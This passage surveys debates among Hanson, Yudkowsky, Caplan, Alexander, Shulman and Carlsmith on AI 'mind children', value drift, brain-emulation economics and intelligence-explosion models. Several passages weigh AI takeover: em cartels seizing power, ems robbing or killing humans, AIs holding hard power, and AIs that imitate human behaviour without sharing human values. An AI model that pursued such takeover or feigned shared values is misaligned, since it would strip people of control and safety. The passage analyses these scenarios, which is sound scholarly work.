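The example answers only the first question. It is also a mild case, because a reader can follow the reasons for the change, and the ems may still love their friends and enjoy their work. Hanson did not name a change he would reject, or a good thing that would survive without anyone wanting it, though some good things probably would. A rainforest is beautiful even though the frogs in it don't care about beauty, and competing firms may produce knowledge that none of them values for its own sake. It is harder to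 see how kindness could last as a by-product among minds indifferent to it.

Hanson forecast that later minds will inherit a great deal from us, while Yudkowsky asked whether the result would be good enough. Hanson's forecast could be correct and the future still terrible, if what survived was accounting and military tactics. The philosophy blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) says that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but that it might also preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity, in which case it would be our "worthy descendants".

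### Descendants without emulation

By 2023 Hanson was arguing for inheritance without relying on ems. His Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. For at least the last ten thousand years, he writes, most of these human genes have been in culture rather than DNA. He argues that people want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy. AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass these on. He concludes that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and that instincts to fight them as strange rivals are an evolutionary mistake.

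Hanson credits the term "mind children" to the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. Some people in the industry seem to apply the idea to their own lives. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports a guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead.

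In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased three conversations in which Hanson explained how he thought the inheritance would work. Hanson reasoned that developers sell more AIs if the AIs act as though they share our values. Adults put children in situations where they have to act as though they share adult values, and the children eventually acquire those values. Hanson saw no reason this should not work with AIs.

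Children absorb human values from their upbringing partly because they start with human brains. A parrot raised in the same house hears the same reproaches but doesn't learn to feel guilty. In Hanson's 2008 account, brain emulations ("ems") would also start with human brains, and later AIs could borrow from them. His newer argument relies on training and market pressure alone to produce the same result. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that people train to fit into the human economy to AIs with values like ours. He also thinks Hanson assumes that laws will still protect people once AIs hold most of the hard power.

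A comparison with dogs gives the forecast some support. In a January 2026 forum discussion of Hanson (2025), *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a participant quoted Maarten Boudry's argument that evolution need not produce selfish AI. Dogs also evolve, but breeders choose which ones reproduce, and they mostly choose friendly ones. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. However, the comparison holds only while people control reproduction, and Hanson expects AIs to help design their successors. Breeders also judge dogs by their behaviour, and an AI could behave like a human for reasons unrelated to human values.

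### What counts as a descendant

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means "descendant" literally, though many readers took it as a metaphor. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he argues, a thing's descendants are the similar future things it causes to exist. If you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop. A novel you write is your descendant too, as are the similar novels it inspires. The descendants most worth indulging inherit more of our features, need our support most, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will probably qualify.

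One commenter replied that very few evolutionary biologists would accept this use of "descendant". The more serious complaint was that calling an AI a descendant does not make people care about it as they care about their biological children, to whom instinct and tradition attach them, especially if the AI might replace those children. Hanson's own list also counts descendants as worthy if they do the least harm to others, so one has to know whether AIs will harm people before deciding that they are worthy, and his opponents were already asking whether they will.

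Hanson's other argument compares AI with space travel. While nobody lives in space, he says, it makes no evolutionary sense to keep everyone on Earth for fear of one day being outnumbered by people in space, because those people would be descendants of people on Earth. AIs, in his view, are also descendants, expanding into the larger space of possible minds. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson calls groups such as "Earth humans" or "our generation" infertile factions, because favouring them does nothing to spread one's genes or ideas in the long run.

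The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told him, according to Lantz, that favouring biological humans is reasonable because being human goes along with other things we care about. Mowshowitz also doubted that anyone knows how to make AIs inherit our ideas and choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that deciding which groups we ought to favour takes moral reasoning and can't be settled by evolution. He added that wanting one's own group to survive is much easier to defend than wanting it to dominate. The space analogy doesn't address the wish to survive, because people can settle on Mars without anyone on Earth having to die.

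### Would human descendants be any better?

Hanson's best reply is that his critics' case against AIs would also condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including biological ones. He wrote the 2025 post after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he summarises it, they argue that training reveals little about what a mind will want in new circumstances, much as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They also argue that few possible minds are happy or embody anything of value. Hanson doubts that joy is rare, that training predicts nothing, and that all our influence has to come early.

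In the forum discussion, Falk Lieder argued that prediction is possible because animals need simple detectors for things that help them survive, so we should expect a new product that resembles those things to trigger the detectors. Erich Grunewald replied that this may explain ice cream but not peacocks' tails, poetry or monasteries. If both are right, developers can expect training to go wrong but won't know what goals their AIs will have instead.

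A commenter on Hanson's original post answered the main objection with an analogy. Not every change to an engine ruins it, even though most ways of banging iron together don't produce a good one. Engineers can deliberately improve the design, while random changes to the blueprint will certainly wreck it. Similarly, people who love fun can pass that love on by choosing to make other minds that share it.

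The analogy is convincing about engines, but Hanson denies that human values have changed by design. He told Mowshowitz that our ancestors would object to our neglect of their gods, family lineages and elders, and that arguments had played little part in the change. If values have drifted for thousands of years without good design, most people's approval of the result needs an explanation. Mowshowitz suggested that human biology limits the drift. He would mostly be fine with a galaxy full of people with the values of China in 2000 BC, but did not expect to feel that way about a galaxy full of AIs. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had suggested something similar in an earlier conversation that Lantz paraphrased, and Hanson told her that anthropology shows that humans are extremely flexible.

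Another explanation is that we approve of the drift in values because it produced us. Carlsmith notes that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, and even minds that wanted to maximise suffering would be grateful that we hadn't interfered with the drift that produced them. He proposes asking instead whether the ancient Greeks would approve of our values after full reflection. Aristotle might come to agree that slavery is wrong, in which case the change was an improvement by his own standards. But Hanson says that reason had little to do with the change. If the Greeks would still be horrified after reflection, and we should leave the future as free as they left it, then Hanson is recommending a future that would horrify us too. Carlsmith concludes that anyone who accepts Hanson's forecast and wants the future to be good has a reason to control it more, though he shares some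 of Hanson's discomfort with such control.

The objection to treating the first AI as a random draw applies to values too. Aaronson did not know what it meant to pick values at random from all possible values, and said that what matters is which values the AIs we are likely to create will have. This supports Hanson's case about the first AIs, which people will make from human materials. Hanson conceded that what happens after those AIs have evolved for a long time is a separate question.

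Hanson was asked how bad a future would have to be before he wished nobody had built AI, and he said he found such judgements very hard. In Lantz's paraphrase, vast uniformity would disappoint him, and he hopes for something complex and interesting. That is a much lower standard than Yudkowsky's, since a complex world could be full of misery. Hanson's acceptance of change also depends on what it would take to prevent it. He thinks nobody will ever be able to hold the values of capable minds constant indefinitely, and that trying would require a world government strong enough to keep civilisation small and confined to the solar system. Someone who thought control required less than this could accept his whole forecast and still want to limit what AIs become.

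Hanson was still defending AIs in September 2026, in a post called *Don't Other AIs*. He was also writing regularly about drift in human culture, and in October he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find new ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". He worries about changing values mainly when too little competition remains to weed out bad changes.

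## How competition would select and change emulated workers

Hanson expected an em economy to be more competitive than ours. His post *Emulations Go Foom*, published on 22 November 2008, early in his debate with Yudkowsky, described how such an economy might begin. The scenario starts with investors looking for a profit and ends with employers copying the most useful minds as often as they like.

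### From the first project to the first sale

Hanson thought the benefit to society might justify a trillion-dollar project with only a 1% chance of producing an em. But investors would capture little of that benefit, and he doubted that anyone who controlled a trillion dollars would believe the engineers. Once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade, and eventually one would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative.

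Hanson expected the leading project's rivals to be no more than about a year behind, because he could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, and news of a success would attract enormous investment. The leading project would then try to make its em cheaper to run by trying many simplifications of the model and checking each time that the em stayed sane. He expected these to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude easily at first, and by much less after that. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could make an emulated bird so much more efficient without understanding how it worked. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. The Roadmap's figures make this plausible, since dropping from its fifth level of detail to its fourth cuts the processing required by at least a factor of a thousand.

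Sales would begin once an em, adjusted for its speed, cost much less than a human's wage in some profession. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept ems, and the first team to make an em might not be the first to sell one. The winners could earn trillions, and their country might become as dominant as Britain once was. Hanson thought information leaks would keep anyone from getting much further ahead than that, but Carl Shulman argued that copies of a few loyal experts could form a cartel strong enough to take over.

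### Why wages would fall

In his 1994 essay, Hanson had already argued that cheap copying would drive wages down. He imagined an em who works as a contract lawyer and does not care whether there are more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can even start in debt and repay the price of its computer from its wages. If she keeps accepting such offers, the number of contract lawyers grows until their pay falls to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Even if most ems refused these terms, copies of a few willing ones could fill every job.

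To use invented numbers, suppose 10,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and clients buy four times as much legal work whenever the price halves. An equally good em costs $20,000 a year to run and agrees to be copied as long as each copy earns at least $25,000. By the time copying has pushed the wage down to that level, the price of legal work has fallen to a quarter of what it was and clients buy 16 times as much. The profession now has 160,000 lawyers earning a total of $4 billion a year, up from 10,000 earning $1 billion. Humans unwilling to work for $25,000 have left.

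Then a second em who is just as good accepts $22,000. Her copies replace all the first em's copies, though the two may differ only in how much they care about small comforts. If running costs later halve every two years, an em costs $625 a year to run after a decade, and no human could live on a wage close to that.

The fall in wages depends on competition. If the first em had no rivals, her copies would have the most money left over in total if she stopped at 62,500 of them, each earning $40,000. Hanson noted in 1994 that some families of copies might want to limit their numbers to control prices. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful tweaks, competition would be strong enough to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em.

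Machines have mostly raised wages until now, but Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that ems would be different. He pictured jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. When the sea covers one job, the people who did it lose work, but the jobs still above water become more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, hurt saddle makers and helped car designers. Ems would be about as good as people at most tasks, so most of the remaining jobs would lie on a wide plateau, and a small further fall in the cost of ems would let them take nearly all of those jobs.

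The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, rejects much of *The Age of Em*, but in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* he reports that he and Hanson agree that intelligent machines will earn only their subsistence while humans keep consuming well above it. Humans would live on what they own, since land and shares would gain value as the economy grew.

### How fast the economy would double

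Hanson first calculated the growth rate in a 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His simplest model gives steady growth of

g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the rate of general technical progress, h is the growth of the human population and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The other letters measure how strongly output depends on human labour (α), on ordinary capital such as factories (β) and on computers (γ).

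Hanson called his numbers conservative. He set a at 1% a year, h at 1.5% and β at 0.5, and he assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. While people do the work, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.02, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years. When machines can replace people, computers take over labour's role, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If customers insist on humans for some services, so that α falls only to 0.05, doubling takes 27 months.

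Growth speeds up because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and because factories can make workers as quickly as employers want them. How fast ems think matters little. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it a myth that fast minds would greatly speed up growth.

The book's own figure is much shorter, at one month, and comes partly from history. By Hanson's estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years when they farmed and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold, and he concluded that another such jump would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a slower pace, between about three weeks and three months.

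Hanson also asked how long factories take to reproduce themselves. In a passage that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he says a factory takes one to three months to make machines similar to those it contains. He also describes a 3D printer that can make half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took just as long to make, or in five weeks if that half took ten times as long.

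Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in his June 2016 review for Econlib. He listed zoning, other regulation and scarce natural resources as bottlenecks, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument could have ruled out farming or industry. He wrote that obstacles delayed those eras but people eventually overcame them, and that the first city or nation to do so with ems might quickly dominate the world. Yudkowsky took Hanson's side in a comment on Econlib, asking which part of the infrastructure would take more than a year to double no matter how far technology advanced.

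A later review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), finds very fast growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but concludes that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. That also seems a fair assessment of Hanson's estimate, which draws on two past jumps and some machines that almost copy themselves. His forecasts about wages and selection don't require growth nearly that fast. Even if the economy took 18 months to double, employers could copy a trained adult far faster than parents can raise a child.

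### A thousand people out of seven billion

Hanson's 1994 essay was mostly about how much faster selection would act on ems than on humans. People who want large families tend to have more descendants, but a human generation takes decades, and children often reject their parents' values. An em copy starts with all of its original's values and can begin work at once. He therefore expected natural selection to become a powerful force in human history again.

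He thought competition would favour capable people who would work for little and value life even when it was hard. Ems who were too reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller part of the population. Those who copied themselves just because they liked company would multiply for a while and then run out of money. Investors would speed up this selection by lending to the ems most likely to repay.

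Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. In his book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members are about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions, and they tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, religious and married. In his 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson described meeting one of seven trillion Georges, whose personality, history and tastes you would already know even though you had never met that particular copy. He said such ems would stay within the usual range of human traits but be a very unrepresentative sample of it.

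As a rough calculation, suppose the ems are copied from the thousand most productive of seven billion people, or one person in seven million. If productivity follows a bell curve, the least productive of the thousand is about 5.1 standard deviations above average. If productivity depended on docility alone, the ems would be copies of the thousand most docile people alive. But if it depended equally on 25 independent traits, a person at the cut-off would typically be only about one standard deviation above average on each, a level roughly one person in six reaches. So the more qualities a job requires, the more ordinary each of an em's qualities is likely to be.

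### Short lives and long ones

Copies that Hanson calls spurs would do most em work. They would start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because nobody has to pay for their rest and leisure, but whatever they learn is lost. Many of their tasks would take about an hour. Hanson cites evidence that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores 1% a minute, so an hour's work requires six minutes of recovery, which a spur can skip.

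His example in the 2012 talk is a plumber who works two hours a day. Every morning his employer makes a thousand copies of him, and each does one two-hour job. Then all but one of them end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off, and he remembers a life of leisure because all his past days went the same way. If he has 14 waking hours left, he and his copies spend more than 99% of their combined waking hours that day working.

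Other ems would live far longer than any human. An employer could train one em and then copy it, so most workers would be near the most productive age for their job. Hanson puts that age at 50 or more subjective years, meaning years as the em experiences them. He expects a mind to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries. It could then retire by running slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, an em would need about a thousandth of the computing and experience a week in roughly 20 years, so a war or collapse in the outside world might end its retirement after little subjective time.

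Selection would also spread the mild attitude to death that Hanson described to Yudkowsky. In 1994 he had compared the end of a short-lived copy to a party that someone was too drunk to remember. People who see it that way would accept jobs that others refuse, so they would become more numerous. Shulman doubted that millions of copies would accept their end peacefully once their employer had no more use for them. Hanson replied later in the debate, in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, that such endings appal us partly because we are rich.

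His explanation works best for the em who decides, before being copied, whether to accept the job. Two hours later, the spur who faces the end has different interests from the copy who survives, and that copy never remembers being in the spur's position. But a clan whose spurs often refused to stop would get a bad reputation and lose work to other clans. Competition would therefore favour people who would accept the job and also stay calm at the end.

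### Which changes have human precedents

Many of these changes have historical precedents. Most people before the industrial era lived near subsistence, as Hanson expects ems to. He expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours a day, and men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He also expects ems to resemble past farmers in valuing honour, order, religion and hierarchy more than people in rich countries do now. Few ems would raise children, which is also true of monks and nuns.

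No human culture has had to deal with exact copies, however. An em could watch older copies of herself in the same job and get a good idea of how her own life would go. Billions of people might remember the same childhood. Soldiers have often accepted death for their comrades, but no soldier has gone into battle knowing that a copy with all his memories up to that morning was safe at home. Nobody knows what three centuries of experience would do to a human mind, either. In 1994 Hanson thought it might go mad in some new way.

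These novelties mostly concern an em's circumstances, while its brain remains a copy of a human one. Selection alone can only choose among existing people, so it can change which kinds of people are typical but can't create a new kind. Ems may still develop unusual desires because they live in unusual circumstances.

### Caplan's docile slaves

Caplan complained that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but assumes throughout that ems are "just as human as you or me". He also pointed out that the book contains very little about biological humans. Hanson answered that he needed ordinary words for creatures that behave like people, and that little would happen to biological humans during an era lasting only a year or two.

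Most of Hanson's forecasts don't depend on whether ems are conscious. A copy of a lawyer drafts the same contract either way, and her wage falls for the same reasons. People's beliefs about ems matter much more, because they affect the law. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan predicted that people would treat ems about as they treat characters in video games. The first owners would then be free to enslave them. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the people scanned believed that ems were human and expected decent treatment, or somebody killed them against their will.

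Caplan's main complaint was that Hanson misjudged what would motivate ems. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He argued that if they did, most of what Hanson wrote in the book about em friendship, love and religion would be wrong. Hanson had once taken this possibility seriously. In 1994 he expected investors to look for capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values". In 2008 he wrote that if docility proved most productive, the em world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few very docile minds.

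By 2016 he thought it would not be the most productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and he asked Caplan to name some who were. He also argued that slavery would bring little profit when free ems already earned barely more than their running costs. In the example of the lawyer who accepts $25,000, an owner who paid only her running costs would save just $5,000.

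But an owner might care more about getting extra work out of a slave than about saving on wages. Caplan suggested on Econlib that the owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and record what they achieve. Every later copy would then have to match that record or suffer horrible pain. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that people who must be creative or persuasive need other motives. Caplan countered that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb in fear of execution, though he conceded that Soviet and Nazi slaves were usually unproductive.

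The evidence does not settle whether Hanson or Caplan is right. Past slave owners could not test identical copies of a worker to measure the worker's limits, so the poor record of slavery is a weak guide to Caplan's method. Today's most productive people are free to quit, so their success does not show how they would perform under threat. The calculation with 25 traits favours Hanson for jobs that need judgement, initiative and tact. Caplan's prediction is more plausible for jobs where an employer can state exactly what it wants and check the result.

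Caplan also objected that if ems have humanlike personalities, as Hanson expects, they might rob or kill the biological humans who own most of the world's wealth. If each em generation had a 0.5% chance of doing so and a hundred generations passed in a human year, the risk would be about 40% a year. Hanson had compared these humans to retirees, whom workers rarely rob because everyone depends on the same laws. He replied that he had called their safety "a reasonable hope" and had promised nothing beyond the em era. Caplan himself was less worried because he expected ems to be docile and never rebel.

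To find out how much of the book depended on this dispute, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan had guessed that at least 90% of the book's details were wrong, and he lowered this to 80% after the test. Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims, or 63%, and half of the 12 came from Caplan's view that ems would be like robots. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson listed forecasts that hold whether ems are docile or independent, including low wages, fast growth, short-lived spurs and cheap training. So the economic part of his scenario could be right even if competition left ems with much less personality than he expected.

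### Alexander's cogs

Alexander liked the book and accepted most of its economics, but he feared what competition would do to em minds. He expected employers to alter workers' minds as well as choose suitable people. Stimulant drugs already help people concentrate, and an em has no body to suffer side effects. An employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to only the useful parts of a brain and restore a backup if something went wrong. Employers might also control the part of a worker's brain that produces feelings of reward, which Alexander considered worse than slavery. Such workers might never think, or want to think, about anything except their task.

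Alexander placed this world on a spectrum that ends in what he called the Ascended Economy, an idea he took from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. In it, companies run by algorithms make goods for each other, and the economy keeps growing with no people left to enjoy it. He saw almost no interesting difference between that and an economy of fully modified ems.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human habits are. He argued that breaks make even motivated people more productive, and that letting their minds wander helps people notice problems and opportunities they would otherwise miss. Workers who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help maintain. Since these habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, he expected employers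 to adapt them to new uses before removing them. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding job and also wrote long essays, was the sort of person an em economy would copy, "pretty much just as he is".

This is a strong reply for an em with a long career, but Hanson also expects spurs to do most of the work. A spur that will end within the hour doesn't need a break, and it has little time to benefit from a friendship or a stray idea. An employer could leave the long-lived em intact, since it has to learn and plan, but suppress everything distracting in the copies made each morning. One of Hanson's readers also argued that a company would always prefer an em that did the same work with 10% less processing. Some spurs would still need tact or imagination, because they work with other spurs and meet unexpected problems. For simpler tasks, though, competition could produce the narrow minds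 that Alexander feared, even while every clan kept a few complete people to copy them from.

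## Whether emulations would soon lead to minds unlike ours

An employer who copies a talented lawyer, or suppresses the distractions in her spurs, still starts from a human brain. In his comments on Hanson's em scenario, Yudkowsky agreed that ems would be human at first, and he placed them in the "modified-human family" rather than the AI family. He expected them to resent exploitation and thought that clever ems who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane in the same way. He was not much impressed by people made of silicon instead of carbon, who would give us the same world but faster. But he doubted that ems would stay human for long.

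### The upgrade dilemma

Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's forecast of much cheaper ems. He argued that a technology able to make em software a thousand times more efficient, without driving the em mad, could also upgrade the em. On this argument, ems either stay too expensive to take over the economy or become cheap and soon stop being human-like.

Hanson's point that most of the savings would come from removing needless detail in the first copy is a good answer here too, because simplifying an em is easier than improving it. Engineers can give the detailed and simplified ems the same problems and reject the simplification if their responses differ. An upgraded em should respond differently from the original, so comparing the two can't show whether a change helped or did subtle damage.

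*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives examples of such savings. A straightforward simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nearly all the updates are wasted. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times as efficient, and less precise arithmetic would double that. Engineers could make both changes without knowing how the brain thinks.

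Even after all these savings, the memo's em still needs between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, while Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 might be enough for the brain's cognitive work. To close this 300- to 1,000-fold gap, engineers might have to use distillation, which means training neural networks to imitate the em or parts of its brain. The memo's author thinks distillation could probably reproduce an em's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that a distilled em's beliefs and memories would develop over months as the original's would.

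A distilled em would also no longer work internally like a brain. Extreme cost-cutting could therefore take an em out of the human region even if nobody wanted to upgrade it. Yudkowsky's dilemma is a weak objection to the first factor of 100, but a much stronger one to the next factor of 1,000.

### Why Hanson expected only tweaks

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains poorly when ems arrive. He therefore expects them to find a limited set of useful tweaks, small adjustments that keep a mind's organisation the same, but no useful way to reorganise it. His plan is to copy brains without understanding them, and people who never learned why a mind works would have trouble redesigning one.

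Tweaks could still be powerful. According to a 2016 review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an em's IQ before the returns diminish. The reviewer considered the assumption that ems are hard to re-engineer one of the book's most uncertain, and expected few sceptics to accept it. The reviewer also raised the possibility that someone could tweak an emulated bonobo into a superhuman mind, which would require brains to be only slightly more adjustable than Hanson assumed. This recalls Yudkowsky's point that a modest change to an ape brain once produced a species that does science.

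Evolution made that change by trial and error over millions of years. Ems would make trial and error much faster. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines engineers who try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies of an em, then use the best performers as templates for the next generation. The engineers could also imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but engineers would need only a few successes, since they could copy them.

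As a rough illustration, an em running at a thousand times human speed could grow from birth to the age of 20 in about a week. If one random alteration in 10,000 helped, a laboratory that raised 10,000 such ems at a time, each with a different alteration, would find one improvement a week, or about 100 in two years. If these could all be combined and each raised productivity by 1%, the ems would be 2.7 times as productive. The laboratory could make these changes without understanding them, and nobody could say in advance how many it would take before the mind was no longer human.

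*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum thread, predicts that emulations would lead to minds unlike ours almost at once. Engineers could make any neuron in an em fire whenever they liked, or change what the em finds pleasant by altering the receptors on its cells. They could also run billions of cheap experiments. The thread concludes that employers would prefer purpose-built minds, so an economy of faithful ems would never last.

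But this argument mostly shows that ems would be easy to change, not that they would be easy to improve. The 2026 memo points out that antidepressants alter how people process emotions, that benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and that changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. Small chemical changes can alter a person without making them much more capable. The memo predicts that making someone much smarter would take a far larger intervention, with effects that are hard to interpret.

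A contributor to *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list discussion, objected to Hanson's comparison of brains to old software. Programmers wrote the old software in explicit detail, while a brain organises itself from a fairly small set of principles and the data it receives. The contributor argued that engineers who learned those principles could build a new mind.

This is a good reply to the claim that brains are too complicated to understand, but it is less convincing about redesigning an adult. An adult's skills lie in the structure that those principles produced over decades, and understanding the principles would not necessarily let engineers rearrange that structure. Engineers could instead change the principles and raise new minds from infancy, as in the imaginary laboratory. The tweaks assumption therefore looks safer for ems copied from experienced workers than for minds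 that grow up as software.

### Human-like black boxes

In his post *True Sources of Disagreement*, published on 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky tried to identify what bothered him most about Hanson's forecasts. He complained that they were full of "little black boxes" that resemble humans but are cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to ask what happens when someone enlarges or redesigns the minds inside.

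Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. From this he concluded that a brain could in principle run a million times faster, and he saw no reason to think its software was any closer than its hardware to the limits of what is possible.

He also argued that extra workers are a poor substitute for better ones. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a century, and four chimpanzees cannot match one human's thinking, although a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of ours. He thought the world had "shattered" twice, when the first replicator appeared and when human intelligence did, and he could not believe that much larger, faster and better-designed minds would leave it intact.

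Hanson replied in the comments that he had discussed whole communities of faster ems, and that any model of minds simple enough for forecasting world trends has to leave out detail. He gave a fuller answer the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008). He found the complaint odd, because people usually accuse economists of assuming too little humanity. The agents in economists' simplest models are identical and selfish, live forever, know everything and never make a mistake, so it is hard to tell whether they are humans or AIs.

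Hanson then considered what a model of AIs should add. AIs could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds, as ems could, but unlike ems they might also buy and sell parts of minds, or reveal their inner workings to prove their honesty. He noted that revealing their inner workings might only push self-deception back to the process that forms their beliefs, so others might also want a record of where those beliefs came from.

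Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would be more like the agents in economic models than humans are. But he thought the models still left out AIs that expand their own brains and redesign their own software. He expected these changes to bring much steeper returns than adding workers. Hanson answered that his models could treat the changes as better mind parts. He said their debate had been about how easily anyone could improve those parts and how much this would help.

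Hanson was right that economists can say useful things about a market without describing the traders' brains, but this does not support his assumption that the workers will stay human-like. A model with interchangeable workers would predict the same low wages if companies replaced every em with a mind less like ours that did the same job at the same cost. Such a model is reasonable for forecasting wages, but it cannot show whether the workers are still people.

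### Shulman's equation

The question of speed had already come up on 22 November 2008, the day Hanson posted his em scenario. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman asked what would happen once a project's own ems were cheaper than the people who designed them. He used three quantities:

- s is the project's stock of knowledge, measured in years of research on emulation design.
- h is its computing hardware.
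- e is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, counted by how much work they do.

The project has h·e researchers at work, so its knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h·e(s).

Efficiency depends on knowledge because researchers use what they learn to make ems cheaper or better.

Shulman did not specify how e depends on s. A simple choice is e = k·s^a, where k is a constant and a measures how strongly knowledge affects efficiency. If a is 0.5, ems become about 0.5% more efficient with each 1% increase in knowledge. The outcome depends on whether a is below, equal to or above 1.

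If a is below 1, starting from knowledge s₀,

s^(1−a) = s₀^(1−a) + (1−a)·h·k·t,

and each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the one before. If a equals 1, then s = s₀·exp(h·k·t), and knowledge doubles every ln 2/(h·k) years. If a is above 1, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and the equation gives infinite knowledge after a finite time.

The table shows what happens if knowledge starts out growing by 10% a year. All times are in years.

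| a | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | First doubling with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

With a = 2, knowledge becomes infinite after ten years, or after one year with ten times the hardware. This cannot really happen, because physics limits how efficient an em can be, but much could change before anyone reached that limit. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky used a similar model in which researchers run on the computers they design. If S is computer speed, his equation amounts to dS/dt = S², which has the same form as Shulman's equation with a = 2.

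Shulman claimed that steady doubling requires a very specific function e, and a different one for each amount of hardware. If hardware is fixed, the function does have to be very specific, because a has to be exactly 1. But it has to differ for each amount of hardware only if someone chooses the doubling time in advance. To double every T years, k has to equal ln 2/(h·T), which depends on h. If any doubling time will do, the same function works with any amount of hardware.

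He added that increasing the hardware tenfold would cause an immediate explosion. In this model, though, ten times the hardware makes the same events happen ten times as fast, whatever the value of a. A doubling that took seven years would take about eight months, which is a dramatic change, but it would not turn a slowdown into an explosion.

Steady doubling is also much less of a special case if hardware keeps growing. If hardware grows at a rate g, knowledge settles into steady growth at the rate g/(1−a) for any a below 1. For example, if hardware doubles every two years and a is 0.5, knowledge eventually doubles every year. So Hanson's forecast that the em economy would settle into a new, faster growth rate is consistent with Shulman's equation.

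Nobody knows the value of a. Hanson expected engineers to find the easy savings first, which suggests a low or falling value. Shulman stressed that only thousands of people would still be making good progress when ems became cheap enough to replace them. He thought a government could then give the project much of its country's computing power, enough to run the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of outstanding scientists.

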